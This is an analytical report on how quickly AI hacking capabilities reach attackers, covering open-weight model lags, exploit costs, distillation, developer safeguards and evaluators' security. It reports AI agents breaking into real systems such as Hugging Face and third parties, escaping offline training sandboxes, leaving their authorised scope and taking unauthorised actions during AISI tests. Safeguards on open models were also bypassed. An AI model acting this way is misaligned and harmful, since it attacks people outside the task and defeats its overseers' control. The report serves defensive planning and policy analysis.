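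The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, is better established. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, OpenAI admitted that a combination of its models had broken in and reached Hugging Face's production database, which holds its live data. A developer has little reason to confess falsely to a break-in, so the admission is strong evidence that OpenAI's models were responsible.

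The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Booz Allen, an American consultancy, regards the Hugging Face breach as the first time a model completed an entire attack outside a laboratory. Booz Allen has a product to sell, but the claim is reasonable if it means an attack that no person directed. The breach removes one doubt about the simulated ranges, because Hugging Face had a real network that nobody had set up for the test. It does not show what an ordinary criminal could do, since few criminals have a frontier developer's computers or its direct access to the models.

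OpenAI said in August that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach, so OpenAI's other models had reached a real company's live data without help from the model that later solved Zero Energy. A model can do damage without passing AISI's hardest test, because some real targets are easier.

Besides the Hugging Face breach, ITPro reports that four versions of Claude had broken into third-party systems. The NCSC traced the incidents to evaluations of frontier models, and Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, said that some of the models had shown "human-like deceptive behaviour" on the open internet. These cases are good evidence that the models can break into real systems, but weaker evidence about how attackers use such models, because nobody had set out to attack those victims.

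The NCSC's records suggest that AI had changed attackers' methods less than the laboratory results might imply. According to techUK's account of the NCSC's annual review, none of the AI use the NCSC observed in real attacks had made a new class of attack possible. The review covers the year to 31 August 2026, which ended before AISI published its Zero Energy results. The finding doesn't rule out serious harm, because an old kind of attack is no less damaging when a model carries it out faster or against more targets.

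The most recent attacks are the hardest to interpret. In December 2026 The Jakarta Post reported that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget described an "AI-powered hack" after which some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days. "AI-assisted" could mean that a model wrote a convincing email or that it found its own way through the network, and neither outlet explained which. The attacks are a reason to believe that people are using AI against governments, but they don't justify changing estimates of what models can do alone until investigators publish which steps a model carried out.

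## How long a capability takes to reach attackers

The Astra models got through Zero Energy with OpenAI's safeguards switched off. Premise 4 is that attackers will have this kind of skill without the developer's controls after the availability lag, A. The lag starts on date T, when a released frontier model first has the capability.

### Routes to the attacker

Attackers can misuse the developer's own service from the day a model is released, so they may not have to wait. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that the group that used Claude this way for espionage in 2025 split complex attacks into smaller pieces and automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Such misuse does not end the availability lag, because the developer's controls still apply, but it gives some attackers limited use of a new capability well before the lag ends.

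Most attackers get a capability when an open-weight model catches up with the frontier. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, can make this happen sooner. Once the model is available to download, some people may still be unable to afford to run it until prices fall. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would have its capabilities immediately, possibly before the model's release. Nobody can measure in advance how long theft would take, so published estimates of the lag are about open models.

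### How far open models trail

To calculate a lag, researchers take an open model released on date D and find the earliest date T on which any closed model did at least as well on the same test:

A = D − T

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, did this with a general index of AI capability. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4 months describe how long open models took to reach GPT-5.4's level and say nothing about when they will reach Fable 5's.

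AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, makes the same kind of comparison for hacking. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, a model from another Chinese company, DeepSeek, because each may have been the best open model at hacking when it came out. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both still matched the same closed models when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used all 96 of its tasks.

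The open models did worse on long attacks. In ten runs on The Last Ones, a simulated network with 32 steps, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore combines two kinds of test and is not a margin of error. The figure fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier of hacking skill even when it was released.

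AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But the new figure comes from only two models and a few ranges. When a model stalls on a range, testers cannot tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before the large jumps of April 2026, and AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

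Other measurements give similar lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, also found GLM-5.2's hacking skill similar to that of Opus 4.6. The Decoder reported that Lyptus put the lag at about 5.7 months. The newest estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026. It uses a version of Epoch's capability index built for hacking, on which the top open model was GLM-5.3, released in August.

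| Measured by | Open models | Lag in hacking skill |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Lyptus | Leading open models, early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

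The October figure makes it doubtful that the gap is still closing. Closed models improved very quickly in the spring of 2026, which alone could have widened the gap again, but differences between the tests could also explain the change. For general capability, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from its October 2025 estimate of three. Four months equals eight points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Hacking skill may therefore spread somewhat more slowly than general skill, although CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite. CAISI found GLM-5.2's general capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking skill similar to that of a model two months newer.

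A lag calculated this way is the shortest that applies to the capabilities an open model brings. If a skill slightly beyond Opus 4.5 had first appeared in a closed model in December 2025, V4-Pro would not have had it, and attackers would have waited six months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026, rather than four. The calculation also leaves out every capability that open models have yet to match, so the average would never include one that developers kept from attackers permanently.

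The differences between these estimates have a limited effect on planning. An 18-month project has to start 14 months before T if the lag is four months, and 11 months before T if it is seven. Even with a lag of ten months, the longest in the table, work has to start eight months before the closed model is released. Changing the doubling time in the earlier projections moved the date of a 12-hour horizon by 22 months, so the uncertainty about T is much larger than the uncertainty about A.

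Adding four to seven months to the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026 gives a date between March and June 2027. That fits Peter Haigh's forecast of 2027, which was also based on AISI's estimates.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Two open models released after AISI's study show how much the lag depends on what counts as having a capability. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, began offering Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it between those dates and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

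Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April, so the lag was less than four months if a single success counts. Measured by the average number of steps completed, the lag was about five months. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, from February, and 22 for Mythos Preview. By July, the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

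The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It measures how far a model gets from triggering a flaw to running code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24, compared with an average of 76.2 for the leading American models, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never ran its own code, while the leading models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. The assessment was preliminary, and the institutes based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking skill on this one benchmark. They switched off the American models' safeguards, as AISI did for Zero Energy.

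An open model that could complete such exploits arrived about a month after Kimi K3's weights were due. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and got complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, close to Mythos Preview's 56. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in late August, so the lag behind Mythos Preview on this test was under five months.

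Independent confirmation of Anthropic's findings is useful because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues for controls on powerful models. CAISI provided some by judging GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to Anthropic's own account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Barry's less alarming estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag puts GLM-5.3 level with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Barry's and Anthropic's results can both be right, because Barry's index covers hacking more broadly and a model can be unusually good at browser exploits. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 with hacking in mind.

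### What an attack costs on an open model

In its July study, AISI used developers' advertised prices to compare the open models' costs with those of the closed models they matched on the short tasks. The costs per task cover only tasks that both models solved every time.

| Models | 100-million-token run, closed | 100-million-token run, open | Per task, closed | Per task, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
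| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 | $46 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 | $1.19 | $12.50 | $0.28 |

The figures for open models are estimates, because AISI ran the models through other hosting companies, whose prices may differ. By these estimates, an attacker could make 71 runs with DeepSeek's V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, so V4-Pro would still be cheaper even if the error were large.

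Cheap tokens can make up for part of the lag. If an open model is one doubling time behind the frontier, its time horizon is half as long. By the rule of thumb from AISI's and Lyptus's measurements, an attacker could match the frontier's horizon by using about 2.5 to 3.2 times as many tokens. Three times as many would cost $138 at GLM-5.2's price and less than $4 at V4-Pro's. But those measurements come mainly from closed models, and GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 suggests that extra tokens may not help an open model as much on a long attack.

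A newer comparison suggests that the price gap has lasted. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, from November 2026, reported on two tests by the evaluation company Vals. In one, a model attacked a simulated company network through its public website. In the other, it had to break into one company to reach another. A DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the tasks on average, and Daybreak, an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners, 81 per cent. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with a different OpenAI model, GPT-6-Sol. The difference of eight percentage points cannot be converted into a lag in months, and tests on which both models do well are a poor measure of the difference between them.

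### Distillation

In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. MeriTalk lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which include the developers of every open model named above. The agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop quotes the advisory as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

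Ten billion tokens of copied outputs would be 0.05 per cent of the 20 trillion tokens of text that a large model may train on, so they cannot replace pre-training. They are more likely to help in post-training, where a weaker model can learn how to approach hard problems from a stronger model's worked solutions. AFCEA reports CISA's view that distillation lets the companies acquire capabilities faster and at lower cost. The agencies' evidence supports the claim that distillation happened, but it does not show by how many months it shortened the lag.

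The quality of the copies is also uncertain. A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that distilled models appear comparable to the original on some benchmarks but do not reproduce its full performance. If so, lags based on benchmarks are too short. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, citing GLM-5.1's hacking skill as a counterexample. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 partly fit the memorandum, since the model was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven behind on long attacks. But a model that had copied nothing would show the same pattern if it was worse at planning over long runs.

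Stopping distillation would not stop open models from improving. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai used AI agents to build training environments for reinforcement learning. A separate grading agent checked that each task was solvable and then scored the model's attempts. A developer can use this method to improve a model at tasks with checkable results, including many hacking tasks, without using a stronger model's answers.

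### What can lengthen the lag

A developer can offer a new model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview first to trusted defenders. This makes the service harder to misuse and also makes the model harder to distill, since competitors cannot copy outputs they never see. The restriction loses much of its effect when another company sells a similar model more widely. Despite Anthropic's restriction, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench within five months.

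Developers of open models can also delay a release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, a short time compared with a lag of four to seven months. The controls themselves added little delay. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts with simple techniques, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the institutes' testers from using it to develop exploits. Retraining can often remove refusals, so a developer cannot rely on them to lengthen the lag.

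American export controls limit the sale of advanced AI chips to China, where the leading open models come from. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, called GLM-5.2 exactly the kind of result the controls were meant to prevent. That criticism is fair if they were meant to keep China from building such models at all. The controls may still have delayed these models, but nobody can observe how long the lag would have been without the controls.

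Hardware is an obstacle mainly for people who want to run the models on their own machines. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) lists GLM-5.2 at 744 billion parameters and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. At one byte per parameter, holding the weights alone would take ten 80-gigabyte H100 chips for GLM-5.2 and 35 for Kimi K3. Few individuals own that much hardware, but anyone can rent it by the hour or pay a hosting company per token.

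### States, criminal groups and lone attackers

A state may face no lag, because it can steal weights, fund its own model or use one from a domestic company before the public can download it. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China will develop hacking capabilities like those of the new American models in slightly less than a year or already has them. Outsiders can't tell which by testing public models, because a government has no reason to publish its best one. An organisation that expects state attackers should therefore plan for a lag near zero.

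Criminal groups can pay for hardware but usually depend on models that others release. They seem to take an interest in new models quickly. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June 2026, and before the end of the month Jason Baker, a security consultant at GuidePoint Security, told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help them. Baker added that many of the AI-written exploits and malware found so far were not very good. A group that has access to a model still has to learn to use it well.

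Even so, such groups can now afford a good exploit. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to work out flaws in the Firefox browser from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. An attacker could have used them to read files on a victim's computer once the victim loaded a web page. This was an experiment, but it used a real browser and took place within about two months of the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

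A lone attacker has less money and often less skill. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, combined two known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention. Almost anyone could afford that. But the 20 minutes came from professional researchers, who knew which flaws to choose and could tell whether the exploit worked, so a beginner might need much longer. An attacker who wants to run a model entirely on a home computer has to wait for smaller models to improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that wait at a year or less for general performance, though the estimate dates from August 2025 and does not measure hacking separately.

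### The dispute over open weights

Critics' main objection to open release is that nobody can undo it or monitor the copies. They also doubt that defenders benefit as quickly as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes one critic, Papadatos, who said that, unlike a hospital, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week. He thought the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly.

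Supporters can point to Hugging Face, which used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) noted that a US ban on Chinese models would have stopped the company from using GLM-5.2, but also that such models could expose defenders to hidden backdoors.

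Price and privacy matter to defenders as well. An organisation can run an open model on its own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone, and the developer cannot change or withdraw it later. Closed models can also refuse legitimate security work. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini complained that hidden restrictions made some newer models worse at this work than older ones. Their company, Hacktron, which sells security testing, gave eight models the same tools and ran each separately on a web application with 15 known flaws. The open models still narrowly trailed the best closed ones.

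Much of the disagreement over open release is about whether defenders could get the same help in another way. If developers gave hospitals and small firms affordable access to closed models that do security work, the case for releasing the most dangerous capabilities openly would be much weaker. Programmes for trusted partners do not yet reach most of these organisations. Individual defenders cannot decide whether models are released openly, and one government can do little about weights that a company in another country has already published. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of frontier models did not cover open ones, so defenders have little reason to expect that regulation will soon give them more time before a capability reaches attackers.

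## How AI developers plan security for their next models

Developers can start preparing for their next model earlier than other defenders can, and they must also protect its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have both organised their preparation around capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards.

### How a capability threshold works

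The developer first describes a dangerous ability that its models do not yet have, such as breaking into well-defended systems without human help. It then chooses tests that should show when a model is close to having that ability, and decides which safeguards must be ready by then. Some safeguards must be in place before training continues, because staff, intruders or the model itself could already cause harm. Others must be in place before employees use the model for ordinary work, or before customers get it.

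The tests need a safety margin because a test score shows only the minimum a model can do, and because a model can improve between tests. Anthropic quantified this margin in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023 and since replaced. Under that policy, Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). The tests were meant to give a warning when a model still had only about a sixth of the effective compute at which Anthropic expected the dangerous ability.

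In the worst case, a model falls just short of triggering the alarm at one test. By the next test, its effective compute has grown fourfold, to two-thirds of the dangerous amount, and the alarm goes off when only a 1.5-fold increase remains. If effective compute grows 15x to 30x a year, that increase takes six to eight weeks. In the best case, the alarm goes off at one-sixth of the dangerous amount, which gives the developer six to eight months, still too little time for an eighteen-month security project.

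### OpenAI's warning and the High level

OpenAI published its own system of thresholds, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The two levels that matter for hacking are High and Critical. A model rated High could help scale up cyber operations by automating them from end to end, or automate the discovery and exploitation of significant flaws, according to SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features*. A model reaches Critical, the top level, if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

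By December 2025, OpenAI expected its models to reach High cyber capability soon. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that success on capture-the-flag exercises had risen from 27 per cent with GPT-5 in August to 76 per cent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The company was therefore "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" High. A developer can follow this rule without forecasting when a model will reach that level. If a model falls short, the developer has put some safeguards in place earlier than necessary, which is usually a smaller mistake than adding them too late.

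OpenAI published the warning in December, only about eight weeks before it released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, the first launch it treated as High. The model's system card described the rating as a precaution. OpenAI could start preparing before it published the warning, but an outside organisation that first learned of the risk in December had very little time to prepare.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

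The Critical level followed seven months after the High level. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. The company had decided this the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. It began tightening security at once. Waiting until it confirmed the Critical rating, on 1 September, would have delayed this work by more than three weeks.

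Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of browser flaws. But its training data might have included information about those flaws, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. OpenAI found that Astra ran code of its choice on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while using far fewer tokens. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it developed working exploits for a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

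These results are mainly evidence for the first condition for Critical, which is about finding and exploiting flaws. They are weaker evidence for the second, and Irregular had found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. That finding doesn't rule out the rating, because meeting one condition is enough. But a Critical rating doesn't prove that a model can get through any well-run network.

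OpenAI has since given the same rating, Critical, to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws. It released the model to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High. Critical is the highest level, so the framework's ratings cannot reflect further gains in attack skill, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's faster and cheaper runs on Zero Energy.

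OpenAI also tests whether a model stays within the limits of its task. In one test, it gave models very hard hacking problems and put forbidden targets within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, had not consistently stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests and that OpenAI had held it back. Developers therefore have to repeat such tests for each version, even when the previous one did well.

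### What OpenAI had to stop

Under the framework, a Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, and OpenAI did not have all of them ready. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped the workloads in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely restart, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

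OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. From 7 August, it stopped any internal work with Astra that did not meet new requirements, which included isolated test environments and better encryption of the weights. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads still had to be moved to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first so that the pause would not delay the research needed to end it.

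In late September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again, after an agent in a supposedly offline training environment reached an outside chatbot. Training restarted on 1 October without live internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company gave its agents a stored collection of web pages instead.

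The new safeguards also take computation and staff time to run. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models uses about 20 per cent as much computation as the activity being monitored. When the system raises a top-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI published its framework, which set out the general security requirement, 32 months before it first suspected that a model was Critical, but it did much of the engineering to secure its research systems after that suspicion arose. A developer that wants to avoid such pauses has to start building secure research systems while its models still score well below the Critical threshold.

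By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes new "safety cases". In general, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

### Anthropic's change of policy

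In October 2024, Anthropic began to tie its assessments less closely to compute. From then on, it required a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute in areas relevant to the risk or six months' worth of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. The second condition covered gains that a developer can make without a much larger training run.

Anthropic went much further in its February 2026 rewrite, dropping its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. It now sets out planned safeguards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and assesses its models in regular Risk Reports.

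Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company would not help anyone by stopping training while others continued. Anthropic also argued that test results often left it unable either to show that a model was dangerous or to rule that out. It added that one company could not meet some of the highest security requirements alone.

Critics thought Anthropic's old promise to stop had been valuable because it was hard to reinterpret under pressure. Chris Painter of METR worried that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The exception for close races is also a problem for defenders, because it removes the promise when developers have the strongest reason to hurry.

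Anthropic has still paused some work since the rewrite. After Claude models got into outside systems during tests, it stopped external hacking evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. It also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning. These decisions suggest that a developer can stop work without a binding promise, but they were short and followed incidents, so they do not show that Anthropic would hold back a whole model because of a test result while a competitor moved ahead.

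### Why stolen weights defeat the other safeguards

Monitoring and account closures work only while a model runs on the developer's own computers, so they cannot stop a thief who has copied the weights. Retraining can remove the copy's refusals, but it may be unnecessary if the thief has stolen a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the guardrails of the public release. Researchers often test such versions, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. The article also raises the possibility that a malicious employee could use a model to pass its own weights to a foreign government.

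Theft before release makes the availability lag (A) negative. If someone steals the weights three months before release, A is −3 months, and a defence that takes 18 months has to begin 21 months before release. A developer that secures its weights only in time for the launch is too late, because they are worth stealing as soon as the model has the dangerous ability, which may be in the middle of training.

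### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND defined five levels of protection against theft. Each is meant to stop most attempts by a given class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough limit of their resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
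| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The levels depend on what attackers can do with these resources, and RAND defined them before models could carry out whole attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so a million dollars would now pay for nearly 6,000 such runs. A frontier developer should be much harder to attack than that simulated company, and many of the attempts would fail in the same way. But a developer whose defences could stop a criminal syndicate in 2024 cannot assume they are enough today.

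RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The limited public evidence suggests that leading developers are still some way from level 5. When Anthropic introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but not the most sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company. That puts its goal at about level 3 at best. OpenAI announced better weight protection in August 2026 but did not name a level.

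Outside commentators are harsher. Transformer called AI companies' cybersecurity "lacking, to put it mildly". In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thought it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was already stealing weights from American companies.

OpenAI's own tests are firmer evidence of weakness. After the Hugging Face breach, it cut most of the connections between its training systems and the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging. Its testing agents then found flaws in almost all the remaining services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The flaws gave the agents limited internet access, and OpenAI has since patched its systems. The result does not show that anyone could have stolen the model weights. RAND's levels cover theft and were not designed to rate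 how well a sandbox contains an agent, as TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* points out. But an undiscovered route out of a research system is a concern for both theft and containment.

### Evaluators have to plan too

Organisations that test dangerous models need safeguards that will also work for the next model. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data transfers during a routine hacking evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents in 10 of 122 runs had taken 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence of real-world harm.

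AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, but admitted that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The judgement may have been right for those models, but nobody had set a date or a capability level at which to review it.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and rebuilt their environments with help from the NCSC. It tightened controls on internet access, which staff must now justify for each test. It also introduced monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and it now designs tasks on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its instructions. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation work could resume.

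This first phase took about nine weeks from the discovery of the incident. In September alone, Anthropic and OpenAI launched Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI still tested Astra before its public release, so the pause did not stop all its work. But a tester that improves its security only after an incident may have to give up some tests just as new models arrive. On 12 October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that progress had outpaced several of the field's practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerged during development.

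### Compute, test results and dates as triggers

A developer can tie its safeguards to the compute used to train a model, to test results or to a schedule. Compute gives the earliest warning, because the developer chooses the size of a training run before it starts. AISI used compute in a similar way in its first year, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the link between training compute and capability could help identify which systems to test.

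A rule based on training compute alone can rank models in the wrong order, as with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It would also miss a model that became better at hacking through specialised training or a larger token budget. Using effective compute corrects for some of this, but only as accurately as the developer can estimate the efficiency gain.

Tests measure an ability directly, whatever produced it, but they can only be run on a model that already exists. OpenAI was already using Astra internally when it discovered how good the model was. Testers may also set the budget too low or use problems the model has seen before. Once a model scores 100 per cent, as Astra did on ExploitBench, the test can't show whether its successor is better.

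The White House has asked American developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. This deadline depends on the release date rather than on any measurement. It gives the government some time to assess a model before release, but less than half the time AISI needed for the first phase of its rebuilding. It also leaves out the months in which a developer trains the model and uses it internally.

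| Trigger | Catches | Misses | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Large training runs, before they begin | Better methods, specialised training, larger token budgets | The developer; outsiders only roughly, from its data centres |
| Test results | Ability from any source | Skills the tests fail to reveal, and risks before testing | The developer; outside testers if they have access |
| Calendar date | Gradual gains that no other trigger has flagged | Sudden gains between two dates | Anyone, if the developer publishes the dates and results |

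A developer can combine several triggers for testing its models and act on whichever comes first. In 2023, Anthropic promised tests every three months as well as after each fourfold increase in effective compute. This leads to more tests and more false alarms, but it avoids depending on one measure that may fail.

These triggers don't help much if the developer can ignore them without anyone noticing. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about safeguards, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assessed catastrophic risks. But OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

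Outside testers depend on the developers' cooperation. Anthropic gave no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their next models with AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AISI gets this access under voluntary agreements, and Narayan acknowledged that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

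## Setting dates with lead times, margins and triggers

AISI can test some models before release, but most defenders can't, so they have to use published forecasts to decide when to begin each project. This is necessary only if some important defences take longer to build than a new capability takes to reach attackers (premise 5).

### The latest starting date

A defence is ready in time if work on it starts on a date S that satisfies

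S ≤ T + A − L

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model to get through Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. If open models follow four to seven months later, attackers will gain this ability without OpenAI's controls between January and April 2027. An organisation that needs 18 months to redesign its network would have had to start between July and October 2025 to be ready in time. If it starts in December 2026, it will finish in June 2028, after 14 to 17 months of exposure.

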